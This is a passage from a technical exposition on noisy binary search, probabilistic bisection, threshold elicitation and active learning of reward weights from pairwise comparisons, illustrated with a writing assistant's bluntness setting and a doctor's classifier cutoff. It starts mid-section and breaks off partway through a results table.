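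### When the assumed reliability is wrong

The designer seldom knows how reliable a user's answers are. Assuming too low a figure slows the search down, but assuming too high a figure can make it fail. In ten typical answers at 80% reliability, eight are correct and two are wrong. The effect on the density at the true threshold depends on the reliability that the designer assumed:

- 67%: the density rises by a factor of 4.4.
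- 80%: it rises by a factor of 6.9.
- 90%: it rises by a factor of 4.4.
- 97%: it falls to 0.72 of its earlier value.

Moderate errors in the assumed accuracy therefore do about the same harm in either direction. If the assumed accuracy is above about 96%, the density at the true threshold shrinks in the long run, because four correct answers can't make up for one wrong one. This doesn't happen at any assumed accuracy between 50% and 80%. QUEST needs the same caution, because a curve that is too steep also gives each answer too much weight.

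### Proofs that probabilistic bisection converges

Castro and Nowak wrote that Horstein's original method "seems to work extremely well in practice" but had few theoretical guarantees. The method is hard to analyse because each query splits the density into another piece, and where later queries go depends on all of the pieces. Waeber and colleagues point out that only the density at the true threshold behaves simply. If answers are 80% reliable, each one multiplies this density by 1.6 with probability 0.8 and by 0.4 with probability 0.2. Its logarithm rises by an average of 0.278 bits per query, which is exactly the channel capacity. After 36 queries, the density at the true threshold is typically about 1,000 times its starting value.

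A convergence proof has to show that the distance between the posterior median and the threshold shrinks. High posterior density at the threshold does not guarantee that the median is close to it, and neither does low entropy. For example, a posterior with two narrow spikes, at 0.2 and 0.8, has low entropy, but an estimate at one spike could be off by more than half the scale.

Waeber, Frazier and Henderson published such a proof in 2013. They say it assumes that the reliability is constant and known and that every query is at the median. If Xₙ is the median after n answers and X* is the threshold, the average of |Xₙ − X*| is at most a constant times e^(−rn), for some r greater than zero. The bound on the average error therefore falls by a constant factor with every query, which is called a geometric rate. The stated result does not give the value of r.

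Later papers describe this result in different ways. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues describe it in terms of the average distance. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) adds that the 2013 paper treats the threshold as a random draw, so the average is over both possible thresholds and possible answers. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (Frazier, Henderson and Waeber, 2016) states that the medians converge exponentially to the true threshold, without mentioning an average.

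If the average error shrinks exponentially, the medians also converge exponentially for almost every threshold that the prior could produce. Suppose the average error is at most a constant times e^(−rn). Then the chance that the error exceeds e^(−rn/2) is at most the same constant times e^(−rn/2). These chances have a finite sum over all n, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma, the error exceeds e^(−rn/2) only finitely many times, with probability 1. Any exceptions form a set of thresholds to which the prior gives zero probability.

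The 2016 paper has a proof for any fixed threshold, but for a modified algorithm. This version repeats each question until one answer leads the other by enough, then updates the posterior using a reliability lower than the true one, much as Burnashev and Zigangirov did. If the answers at every point are more reliable than some fixed figure above 50%, the error shrinks exponentially in the total number of answers, including repeats. The modified algorithm is mainly meant for answers that become less reliable near the threshold, a case in which the exponential rate no longer holds.

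*Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, returns to the basic algorithm. Its abstract says the convergence rate was unclear until now and claims to resolve a long-standing question by proving that the rate is geometric. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the 2013 theorem, which already gave a geometric rate for the average error. The new paper's clearest contribution is its method of proof, which follows the queries directly and shows that they move back and forth across the threshold while getting closer to it. A guarantee for every fixed threshold that doesn't require repeating questions or understating the answers' reliability would also go beyond the 2013 result.

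The abstract also calls the rate optimal because it matches that of binary search with reliable answers, but the two rates match only in form. With reliable answers, each query halves the error. At 80% reliability, the information limit corresponds to dividing the typical error by only about 1.21 per query.

### Errors that do not occur at random

All of these proofs assume independent errors. A separate line of research, which began with a question posed by Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, treats the search as a game against someone who may lie on purpose. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues report that no method can guarantee finding the target if up to a third of all the answers may be lies, but that a number of queries proportional to log N is enough if the limit is any fraction below a third. If the limit applies at every stage of the game and not just at the end, that many queries is enough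 for any fraction below one half.

Random errors are much easier to handle than deliberately chosen ones. If a user's answers are wrong at random 40% of the time, the designer needs about 500 queries, but someone who can choose which 40% of the answers to get wrong can defeat any method. Errors that aren't random can be a problem even when nobody is trying to mislead. Suppose the writing assistant's user is in a bad mood and rejects everything for the first 20 of 59 queries. Probabilistic bisection treats those refusals as 20 independent pieces of evidence for a very low threshold. Each refusal multiplies the density at the true threshold by 0.4, and a correct answer multiplies it by only 1.6, so it takes about two correct answers to make up for one refusal. Making up for all 20 would take about 39 correct answers, which is all the remaining queries.

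## Answers that become less reliable near the threshold

Most people are sure about cases far from their threshold and undecided about cases close to it. Binary search quickly reaches the close cases, so most of its questions are about them. Suppose the writing assistant's user has a threshold of 638 and a logistic response curve with s = 20. The table gives the chance of each answer that the ten-question search needs to end at 638.

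| Setting | 500 | 750 | 625 | 688 | 657 | 641 | 633 | 637 | 639 | 638 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the answer needed | 99.9% | 99.6% | 66% | 92% | 72% | 54% | 56% | 51% | 51% | 50% |

The last five answers are close to random, and the chance of getting all ten right is under 2%. Ending at 637 or 640 would do no harm, but a mistaken "no" at 625, which happens one time in three, permanently limits the search to values below the threshold.

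In the fixed-error model of the previous section, answers are equally reliable however close the query is to the threshold. On a logistic curve, a query at a small distance d from the threshold gets the correct answer with probability about 1/2 + d/(4s), so the number of answers needed to tell which side of the query the threshold is on grows as 1/d². The error therefore shrinks exponentially only until the remaining range is about as wide as the sloping part of the curve. For this user, that takes about five questions. Reducing the standard error to four settings then takes about 100 more.

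### How flat the curve is at the crossing

Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, extend this reasoning to curves of other shapes. They describe the curve near the threshold θ with an exponent κ (kappa), which is at least 1:

|P(yes at x) − 1/2| ≈ c |x − θ|^(κ−1)

More precisely, the left side must lie between two constant multiples of |x − θ|^(κ−1). If κ = 1, the probability of a "yes" jumps at the threshold, as in the fixed-error model. If κ = 2, the probability is approximately linear where it crosses one half, as with every logistic curve. If κ > 2, the curve is flat at the crossing.

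Castro and Nowak expect κ = 2 to be the most common case, because random error in the measured position smooths a jump into a slope. The writing assistant's remarks at any one setting will differ a little in bluntness, so even a user with a perfectly sharp standard would have a sloping response curve.

A short calculation gives the best possible rates. At distance d from the threshold, an answer favours the correct side by about d^(κ−1), so finding the correct side takes about 1/d^(2κ−2) answers. An active learner can put nearly all of its n queries at about that distance, which gives

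d ∝ n^(−1/(2κ−2))

A passive learner spreads its queries over the whole scale, so only about n × d of them fall within d of the threshold. Setting n × d equal to 1/d^(2κ−2) gives

d ∝ n^(−1/(2κ−1))

Castro and Nowak state their results in terms of classification error, which is how much more often a cutoff at the estimated threshold mispredicts the user's answers than a cutoff at the true threshold would. Over the whole scale, the classification error is 0.48 percentage points if the cutoff is at 618 instead of 638, and 0.12 points if it is at 628. Halving the distance divides the error by four, because fewer settings are on the wrong side of the cutoff and the user is closer to undecided about each of them. In general, classification error is proportional to d^κ, so its rates are n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) for active learning and n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) for passive learning.

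| κ | Curve at the crossing | Classification error, active | Classification error, passive | Location error, active | Location error, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jumps | exponential | n^(−1) | exponential | n^(−1) |
| 1.5 | Vertical at one point | n^(−3/2) | n^(−3/4) | n^(−1) | n^(−1/2) |
| 2 | Straight slope | n^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |
| 4 | Flat, like a cubic | n^(−2/3) | n^(−4/7) | n^(−1/6) | n^(−1/7) |

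For κ = 2, reducing the location error tenfold takes 100 times as many active queries or 1,000 times as many passive ones. These rates are for the worst case among curves with the same κ and leave out constant factors.

Castro and Nowak conclude that active learning loses its advantage as κ grows, because a very flat curve gives the learner almost no guidance. This holds for classification error, but to reach a given location error ε, a passive learner still needs about 1/ε times as many queries as an active one at every κ above 1, because only a fraction ε of its queries are close enough to the threshold to help. The two results are consistent because, on a flat curve, a cutoff far from the threshold can predict answers almost as well as the best cutoff.

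### An algorithm that reaches the active rate

Castro and Nowak nearly reach the active rate with the Burnashev-Zigangirov algorithm from the previous section, which queries only the points of a grid. They make the grid finer as the number of queries grows and set the assumed reliability to that of the least reliable answers on the grid. This fails if a grid point is on the threshold, where the answers are coin tosses. They therefore run three searches on grids each shifted by a third of a cell. At most one grid can have a point very close to the threshold, so they accept a result on which two searches agree. They call this "somewhat wasteful", since in effect only a third of the queries contribute.

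In 2006 Castro and Nowak published a more efficient version that uses one grid. It samples a cell from the posterior, then queries one of the four grid points around it, so that most queries avoid the point nearest the threshold. They simulated 1,000 searches on a response curve with a constant slope of one half and thresholds drawn at random. The active method had a lower classification error than passive sampling at every number of queries, n. Its error fell as 1/n and the passive error fell as n^(−2/3), as predicted.

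The proof for this version requires the learner to know both κ and c. In practice, the grid spacing mattered little, but the size of each posterior update mattered a lot. If the update size doesn't shrink at the right rate as the number of queries grows, the error falls more slowly.

### The saving when the designer knows that the curve is logistic

The passive learner in these results doesn't know the shape of the curve away from the threshold. A designer who knows everything about the curve except its position can learn from queries anywhere on the slope. Passive learning then does much better, and choosing queries reduces the number needed by only a constant factor.

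Take a scale of length 1 and a logistic curve with s = 0.05, and write a for 1/s, which is 20. If p is the probability of a "yes", one answer carries Fisher information a²p(1 − p) about θ. At the threshold, p is one half, so the information is 400 × 0.25 = 100. For a query at a random point, the average is the integral of the information over the scale. The curve falls at the rate a × p(1 − p), so

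∫ a² p(1 − p) dx = a × (total fall in p along the scale) ≈ a = 20

The total fall is very close to 1 unless the threshold is near one end, so a query at the threshold provides a/4 = 5 times as much information as a random one. A standard error of 0.01 takes at least 100 queries at the threshold or about 500 at random. A standard error of 0.001 takes at least 10,000 or about 50,000, which is still a ratio of five. With fully reliable answers, however, the ratio keeps growing as the required precision increases.

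The factor of five assumes that every active query is exactly at the threshold. A real search uses some queries to approach the threshold, and its later queries are still slightly off. These small misses lose little information, since a query at distance s from the threshold still provides 79% of the maximum.

For a scale of length L, the factor is L/(4s), the same as if random queries were fully informative on a stretch of length 4s and uninformative elsewhere.

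| s, on a scale of 1,000 settings | Random queries needed per query at the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 250 | 1.3 |

The last row is for a threshold in the middle of the scale, where L/(4s) is slightly too low because the curve extends past both ends. For the user with s = 20, reaching a standard error of four settings takes about 100 queries placed at the threshold or 1,250 placed at random. If earlier users' thresholds were all between 540 and 740, the designer could spread fixed queries over that range and need only about 250. A good prior can therefore provide much of the reduction in queries that active learning would.

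Random queries do this well only if the curve is logistic. If the user's curve has a longer tail on one side, a logistic fit to random queries can converge to a point away from the true 50% threshold, and more answers won't correct it. An estimate from queries near the threshold depends much less on the curve's shape elsewhere. When the designer doesn't know the shape, choosing queries can therefore reduce the number of answers needed by more than a factor of five, and the reduction grows with the required precision, as in the κ = 2 row of the earlier table.

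### Accepting any setting close enough to the target

Distinguishing setting 637 from setting 638 would take tens of thousands of answers, and a designer has little reason to try. Karp and Kleinberg (2007), in *Noisy binary search and its applications*, set out a version of the problem that allows for this. They imagine a row of coins, each with a higher probability of heads than the one before. The searcher can toss any coin at any time and must find where the probability of heads crosses a target level.

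The searcher also chooses a tolerance ε, and any place where the probability is within ε of the target counts as correct. For the writing assistant, each setting is a coin and heads is a "yes", and the settings are numbered from bluntest to mildest. With a target of 50% and a tolerance of 0.1, the designer can stop at any setting that this user accepts between 40% and 60% of the time, which means any setting from 630 to 646.

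The tolerance ε applies to the probability of a yes, not to the position on the scale, so more settings count as correct when the curve is gradual than when it is steep. This limits the number of queries while assuming only that the curve never changes direction. Karp and Kleinberg showed that, for N settings and a fixed level of confidence, the number of queries needed is proportional to (log N)/ε².

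### The capacity formula for any target level

Gretta and Price found the constant that this result leaves open. The hardest case is a curve where every setting on one side of the threshold has a "yes" probability of τ − ε and every setting on the other side has τ + ε, where τ is the target level. Each answer then carries at most C bits of information about the threshold:

C = max over q of [ H((1 − q)(τ − ε) + q(τ + ε)) − (1 − q)H(τ − ε) − qH(τ + ε) ]

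H is the entropy from the previous section, and q is the probability that a query lands on the side where "yes" is more likely. As before, the formula subtracts the part of the entropy that comes from randomness in the person's answers. For a small tolerance, C is approximately ε²/(2τ(1 − τ) ln 2).

With τ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, the best q is 1/2 and C is 1 − H(0.4), the same as when answers are 60% reliable everywhere. The leading term for 1,000 settings is therefore again about 343 queries. If the designer knows that the curve is logistic with s = 20, about 100 queries are enough to get within eight settings of 638 roughly 95% of the time.

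A target of 75% with the same tolerance has a leading term of 253 queries. Stricter targets seem to need fewer queries because answers are less random when one answer is more likely than the other. However, the curve is less steep at 75%, so the tolerance covers about 22 settings instead of 16. To keep the same precision in settings, the designer has to shrink ε in proportion to τ(1 − τ). The approximation for C then makes the number of queries proportional to 1/(τ(1 − τ)), the same pattern as in the Fisher information table, so a 90% target takes about 2.8 times as many queries as a 50% target.

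### Gretta and Price's algorithm

For a 50% target, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run probabilistic bisection on the gaps between neighbouring settings for slightly more than log₂ N / C queries, with an assumed reliability of 1/2 + ε (60% for a tolerance of 0.1). Record the gap that contains the posterior median each time.
2. Sort the recorded gaps by position and keep a few evenly spaced ones.
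3. Run the same search on this short list, which leaves at most seven candidates.
4. Query the remaining candidates repeatedly to estimate their acceptance rates, and return one that is within the tolerance.

For other targets, the algorithm queries a point slightly away from the median and updates the posterior by different factors. For example, with a target of 75% and a tolerance of 0.1, it queries the point with 52% of the posterior on one side.

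The main difference from ordinary probabilistic bisection is how the algorithm chooses its final answer. It can't rely on the point where the search ends, because answers near the threshold may be less than 60% reliable and can shift the posterior in the wrong direction.

The list of visited gaps is more dependable. Let w be the posterior probability of the correct gap. On average, a query outside the tolerance raises log₂ w by at least C bits, while a query inside it can lower log₂ w by at most 5C bits. Since w starts at about 1/N and can't exceed 1, log₂ w can rise by at most about log₂ N overall. If the search stayed outside the tolerance for more than log₂ N / C queries, the expected rise would exceed that limit. Gretta and Price use this argument to prove that, with high probability, at least a fixed share of the visited gaps are within the tolerance. If the gaps kept in step 2 are spaced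 closely enough, at least one of them is correct.

The total number of queries is at most

(1/C) × (log₂ N + lower-order terms)

The lower-order terms depend on N and the required confidence, and Gretta and Price describe them as far from negligible at realistic sizes. In their experiments, the extra search in step 3 took 28% of the queries. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the factor 1/C in the worst case.

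### Why plain repetition is hard to beat

An alternative is the repeated binary search from the previous section. If the user is 60% reliable at every setting, asking each of the ten questions 161 times, or 1,610 queries in total, finds the threshold with 95% confidence. In theory, repetition is inefficient on very long scales, because a search with more steps has more chances of a mistake, so each step needs more repeats. The two algorithms that Karp and Kleinberg proposed in 2007 avoid these extra repeats.

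Gretta and Price found that both algorithms perform worse than plain repetition at any practical value of N. One backtracks after apparent mistakes, and the other updates a set of weights more cautiously than Bayes' rule would. They estimate that, even after tuning, the better algorithm outperforms repetition only when N exceeds 2 to the power e³¹, a number with trillions of digits.

Their experiments compared the algorithms by the number of queries each needed to succeed about 85% of the time. The researchers measured this with their own search method, treating the query budget as the scale and a successful run as a "yes", and looking for the budget at which the success rate crossed that level. The test curves had a tolerance of 0.1. One changed abruptly and had a 50% target, one had a 75% target, one had unequal gaps on the two sides, and one changed gradually across a band of settings.

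With 1,000 settings and the abrupt 50% curve, the backtracking algorithm needed more than 2.9 million queries, while the other three methods each needed fewer than 6,000. Repetition needed fewer queries than the 2007 weighting algorithm on all four curves. Gretta and Price's algorithm needed fewer than repetition from about 1,000 settings upwards, and at a billion settings repetition needed 2.3 times as many.

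The new algorithm therefore begins to help at about the size of the writing assistant's scale. A designer with a few hundred settings could reasonably use repetition instead. The gain is also limited because the algorithm treats every answer as barely reliable, including those at setting 500, where this user says "yes" 99.9% of the time. Gretta and Price leave open how to design a search that takes advantage of easier curves.

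### Bisection when the designer doesn't know the error rates

The modified bisection that Frazier and colleagues analyse, which repeats each question until one answer leads by enough, doesn't require the designer to know how reliable the answers are. After m answers at the same point, the lead has to be at least

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

The constant γ limits the chance of a mistake. If the point is not exactly on the threshold, the test is certain to stop eventually, and it indicates the wrong side with probability at most γ/2. Statisticians call this a test of power one. With γ = 0.4, each test at such a point is at least 80% reliable, so the search can update its posterior with an assumed reliability slightly below 80%.

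These tests become very long near the threshold. For the user with a threshold of 638, the next table shows roughly how many answers it takes for the average lead to reach the stopping value.

| Setting | Chance of the more likely answer | Answers before the test stops |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.9% | 6 |
| 625 | 66% | 115 |
| 633 | 56% | 1,000 |
| 637 | 51% | 37,000 |

The error of the posterior median shrinks exponentially with the number of points tested, but much more slowly with the number of answers, because most of the answers go to the points closest to the threshold. Frazier and colleagues prove that, on curves that cross one half with a nonzero slope, the median can't match the 1/√T rate that Robbins and Monro's rule achieves after T answers. They get arbitrarily close to that rate with a weighted average of all the points tested, which gives more weight to points with longer tests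 because a long test is a sign that the threshold is near.

Bisection still has some advantages over Robbins and Monro's rule. The designer doesn't have to choose a step size that suits the unknown slope, and can get a valid confidence interval after any number of answers.

These benefits matter less when the designer can collect only a few dozen answers. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* reports that the power-one test performs poorly with few queries. The paper's alternative is to query each point a fixed number of times, use the answers to estimate how reliable they are at that point, and update the posterior with that estimate.

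Estimating reliability from the share of majority answers overestimates how reliable people are near their threshold. If a completely undecided user answers ten times, the majority answer makes up 62% of the answers on average, although the user's true reliability is 50%. The posterior then moves too far in response to answers that contain no information. In the paper's experiments, querying at a random point of the posterior instead of always at the median was crucial to keep these errors from building up.

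### Questions that stay clear close to the target

All of these methods ask a question that gets harder as the search gets closer. Lim and Auer (2012), in *Noisy Search with Comparative Feedback*, study a search in which this need not happen. A user has a particular image in mind, and the system shows two images and asks which is more similar to it. In one of their models, the answer depends on the ratio of the two distances to the target:

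P(choose the first) = 1 / (1 + (d₁/d₂)^k)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the target to the two images, and k measures how reliably the user picks the closer image. If k = 2 and the target is twice as close to the first image as to the second, the user chooses the first image 80% of the time, whether the distances are 100 and 200 or 1 and 2. The system can therefore move the two images closer together as the search narrows without making the question harder.

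Lim and Auer divide the posterior into four parts of equal probability and find the shortest. The system then shows the two images at the ends of a neighbouring part. If the target is in the shortest part, it is at least twice as close to one image as to the other, so every answer provides at least a fixed amount of information. The number of queries therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of images, but the guaranteed bound has a large constant. For 1,000 images in a line and k = 2, the bound is about 1,100 queries on average, and doubling the number of images adds about 110.

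For the writing assistant, the equivalent question would be which of two remarks is closer to the bluntest criticism the user would accept. Remarks at settings 637 and 640 probably look the same to this user, whatever the ratio of their distances from 638. Lim and Auer's other model fits this case better because the answer depends on the difference between the two distances, d₁ − d₂, through a logistic curve like the Bradley-Terry model's. They prove that the number of queries still grows with log N, but the constant depends on the smallest gap between items. As that gap shrinks, the user has to choose between near-ties, and the answers again become close to random.

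## Learning reward weights from chosen comparisons

The writing assistant's criticism varies in more than bluntness. A remark can also be specific or vague, long or short, and users trade these qualities off against one another. A common model gives each response a list of numerical features, φ, and defines its reward as a weighted sum:

r(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … = w · φ(A)

The designer can measure each option's features, φ, and wants to learn the user's weights, w. If a user who answers reliably prefers A to B, then w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is positive. The weights that make the two rewards equal form a plane through the origin, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of it.

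With two features, the plane is a line. Suppose users value specificity and gentleness, and remark A scores 3 and 1 on them while remark B scores 1 and 2. The difference is (2, −1), so a user prefers A if 2w₁ is greater than w₂. Doubling both weights would not change any answer, so only their direction matters. This direction is an angle between 0° (only specificity counts) and 90° (only gentleness counts). The user prefers A if the angle is below 63.4°, so the comparison is a threshold query about the angle. A designer who can choose the remarks freely can place each new dividing line in the middle of the remaining range, as in binary search.

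With d features, the direction of the weights is described by d−1 angles, so covering the possible directions with precision ε takes roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) candidates. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining candidates, the search would need about (d−1) log₂(1/ε) comparisons, or about 60 for ten features and a precision of 0.01. However, candidates in several dimensions have no natural order, so there is no obvious midpoint to query.

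### Generalised binary search

Nowak's *Generalized Binary Search* treats ordinary binary search as picking the correct threshold function from a finite list, and extends the idea to other yes-or-no functions. At each step, the learner asks the query that splits the remaining hypotheses most evenly between "yes" and "no", then discards those that the answer contradicts. The method's uses include finding faults in machines and diagnosing disease.

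Sometimes no query splits the hypotheses evenly. Suppose a user accepts exactly one of the 1,000 bluntness settings. A "no" to setting 412 rules out only that setting, so the search could take 999 questions. Generalised binary search is fast only when the queries suit the hypotheses, so that a typical answer rules out a large share of those remaining.

Nowak gives a condition for this in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009). He calls two queries k-neighbours if at most k hypotheses predict different answers to them. The condition is that a chain of k-neighbours connects every pair of queries. On the bluntness scale, k is 1, because moving from setting 500 to setting 501 changes the prediction of only one hypothesis.

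Each step along the chain changes at most k predictions. If most hypotheses predict "yes" at one end and "no" at the other, the majority must switch somewhere in between, and one of the two queries at the switch splits the hypotheses almost evenly, unless the number remaining is small compared with k. The argument also needs queries with opposite majorities. There are none in the case of the user with one acceptable setting, because most hypotheses predict "no" to every query.

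Weighted-sum rewards meet both requirements if the designer can produce responses with any features. Slowly rotating the difference φ(A) − φ(B) changes the predictions one at a time. A half turn swaps A and B and reverses every prediction, so at some angle in between, the predictions split nearly evenly.

Designers more often have to choose from a fixed pool of responses, where the steps between queries can be large. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (Liang, 2018) shows that k is at least √n/2 for n hypotheses in four discrete problems, including linear classifiers with a fixed pool. With a million hypotheses, k is at least 500, so Nowak's condition gives almost no useful bound. Liang's weaker condition allows neighbouring queries to differ on many hypotheses, as long as some other query splits off a fixed fraction of those hypotheses. All four problems meet this condition,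 so a number of queries proportional to log n is still enough.

These results assume reliable answers. Nowak's *Noisy Generalized Binary Search* presents the first optimal algorithm for unreliable answers and applies it to thresholds in several dimensions. Like probabilistic bisection, the algorithm lowers the weight of hypotheses that disagree with an answer instead of discarding them.

### Metric elicitation

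The doctor mentioned earlier, who is choosing a diagnostic classifier, has just two weights to reveal. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, learn the weights by asking which of two classifiers the doctor prefers. In the simplest version, the value of a classifier depends on its rates of true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN):

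value = m₁₁ × TP + m₀₀ × TN

In the earlier example, catching a sick patient counts four times as much as clearing a healthy one, so m₁₁ is 4 and m₀₀ is 1. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, flagging is worth 4p on average and clearing is worth 1 − p. These are equal at the cutoff, p = 0.2. In general, the best cutoff is m₀₀/(m₁₁ + m₀₀), so finding the weights is the same task as finding the cutoff. The procedure needs a model that already estimates each patient's probability of disease (*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, 2022).

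As the cutoff rises from 0 to 1, the classifier's value to this doctor increases until the cutoff reaches 0.2 and then decreases. The search looks for this peak. One comparison shows which of two classifiers has the higher value, but the peak may be between them. The original algorithm uses four comparisons to halve the range. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a version for human subjects that uses at most three.

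If the value has a single peak and the answers are reliable, two comparisons are enough. Let C, D and E be the classifiers one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along the range:

1. Compare C with D. If C is better, the peak is below D, so keep the lower half.
2. If D is better, compare D with E. If E is better, keep the upper half. Otherwise keep the middle half, from C to E.

The table shows this search for the doctor whose best cutoff is 0.2. The tangent of the angle is m₀₀/m₁₁. For simplicity, the patients' disease probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the doctor always prefers the cutoff closer to 0.2.

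| Halving | Range of angles | Cutoffs of C, D and E | Doctor's answers | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° to 90° | 0.29, 0.50, 0.71 | C over D | 1 |
| 2 | 0° to 45° | 0.17, 0.29, 0.40 | C over D | 1 |
| 3 | 0° to 22.5° | 0.09, 0.17, 0.23 | D over C, E over D | 2 |
| 4 | 11.3° to 22.5° | 0.20, 0.23, 0.26 | C over D | 1 |
| 5 | 11.3° to 16.9° | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 | D over C, D over E | 2 |

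After seven comparisons the angle is between 12.7° and 15.5°, which puts the cutoff between 0.18 and 0.22. The doctor therefore values catching a sick patient between 3.6 and 4.5 times as much as clearing a healthy one. A search that needed four comparisons to halve the interval would take 20 to reach the same result. The version for human subjects stops when the search interval is 0.05 or less, which is about the same precision if the angle is in radians. Its subjects compare confusion matrices, which are tables of a classifier's correct and incorrect results.

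In the third halving, D and E are almost equally far from the best cutoff, so the doctor could easily pick either one. Both answers are safe because the peak is between D and E, and the search keeps that range after either answer. Late in the search, neighbouring classifiers are so similar that the doctor may choose wrongly even when both are on the same side of the peak. By then the remaining range is narrow, so the mistake has little effect.

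Comparisons can reveal a cutoff here because the classifiers are themselves cutoffs, unlike two pieces of criticism.

The method also extends to more complicated trade-offs. According to Stanford's slides, ratio metrics such as the F-score need two binary searches. A problem with K classes needs a number of comparisons proportional to K² log(1/ε).

### Thresholds that constrain one another

Some problems have many thresholds, and an answer about one can narrow the range of possible values for the others. Singla, Tschiatschek and Krause (2016), in *Actively Learning Hemimetrics with Applications to Eliciting User Preferences*, consider a website that offers users a discount to switch from one restaurant to another, which the user accepts or refuses. Each ordered pair of restaurants has its own threshold, the smallest discount that would get the user to switch from the first to the second.

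Suppose the discounts range from $0 to $16 and each threshold must be accurate to within 50 cents. A binary search for one threshold takes five offers. Twenty restaurants make 380 ordered pairs, so searching for each pair's threshold separately would take 1,900 offers. Singla and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that a direct switch never requires a larger discount than the total for switching through a third restaurant. If $3 is enough to move someone from A to B and $2 from B to C, then $5 is enough to move them from A to C.

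The saving depends on which pairs the website asks about. If a user considers all 20 restaurants interchangeable, the website could pick one restaurant and ask only about switches to and from it. Six offers for each of those 38 pairs, 228 in total, would show that their thresholds are at most 25 cents, which implies that every other threshold is at most 50 cents. Always asking about the most uncertain pair would save no offers, because it lowers all the upper limits at the same pace, so two of them never add up to less than a third. Singla and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem. If n restaurants fall into K tight groups, the number of offers it needs grows in proportion to nK instead of n².

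### Volume removal and information gain

In 2017 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied the geometry of reward weights to robots. A person watches two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to change lanes, and picks the better one. The program keeps a posterior over the weights. For each possible comparison, it works out how much volume each answer would remove from the posterior and takes the smaller amount. It then chooses the comparison for which that amount is largest.

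In 2018 Erdem Biyik and Sadigh extended this to batches, where the program chooses several comparisons before it sees any of the answers. The comparisons in a batch need to differ, because near-duplicates would cut away the same part of the space. According to Stanford's slides, a simulated car drove erratically before any queries, stayed in its lane after 30 and avoided collisions after 70.

Volume removal has a flaw when people's answers are partly random. Let p_w be the probability that a person with weights w picks A, and let p̄ be its average over the posterior. If the person picks A, the program multiplies the posterior at each w by p_w, which removes a share 1 − p̄ of the total. If the person picks B, it removes a share p̄. The rule therefore chooses the comparison that maximises the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄, so no comparison can score higher than one with p̄ = 50%.

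An average of 50% can mean that different weights predict opposite answers. It can also mean that every person would be guessing. Information gain separates these cases with a second term:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_w)

H is the entropy in bits, as in the earlier sections. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the weights. The next table shows four comparisons for a case where two sets of weights are equally likely.

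| Comparison | P(pick A), first weights | P(pick A), second weights | Volume removed, at least | H(p̄) | Average H(p_w) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Two similar trajectories | 65% | 35% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| A fairly clear contrast | 90% | 20% | 45% | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A very clear contrast | 95% | 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

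Volume removal gives a comparison between a trajectory and itself the same score as the clearest comparison, and a higher score than the fairly clear one. Nobody can answer such a comparison meaningfully, and its information gain is zero. When people answer without error, every p_w is 0 or 1 and the second term is zero. Both rules then select the most even split, as in generalised binary search.

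Choosing questions by information gain can still waste some of them. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this method outperformed volume removal in earlier work, but object that it tries to learn every weight precisely. Some weights affect only a few trajectories, and many different sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. For example, if hardly any of the writing assistant's remarks contain a joke, finding the user's exact weight on humour is worth few questions.

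Their alternative lets the designer define when two reward functions agree, for example when they rank trajectories the same way. It then picks the query after which two reward functions drawn from the posterior should agree most closely. Information gain is a special case of this method. In simulations where about 95% of the answers matched the true reward, Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% over information gain when the learned reward was applied in a new setting. A designer who needs only a cutoff could, in principle, define agreement as placing the cutoff at the same point.

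### Cutting in batches that tolerate wrong answers

A program that discards every reward function inconsistent with an answer has the same weakness as ordinary binary search, because one wrong answer permanently removes the true reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* by testing each reward function against a batch of answers. If the batch has ten comparisons and the designer expects up to 20% of the answers to be wrong, the program keeps every reward function that agrees with at least eight of the answers. The true reward is then kept as long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers.

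The reward functions are neural networks, so the program can't list them all. It trains a sample of 16 that satisfy the constraints so far and generates trajectories with them. It requests a judgement on a pair only if enough of the networks disagree with the rest, which in the experiments means at least five of the 16.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the number of comparisons when answers are reliable. The bound grows roughly with log(1/ε), where ε is the share of comparisons the learned reward gets wrong, and is proportional to the complexity of the reward model, which can be very large for a neural network.

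The experiments used a computer program in place of a human. It ranked trajectories by their true reward, and the researchers flipped a chosen share of its answers in each batch. They compared the method with a baseline that fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the answers. Each figure below is the average true reward over five runs.

| Task | Controller given the true reward | Baseline, no wrong answers | Baseline, 30% wrong | Batch cutting, no wrong answers | Batch cutting, 30% wrong |
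|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 148.6 | 143.3 | 42.8 | 137.8 | 111.3 |
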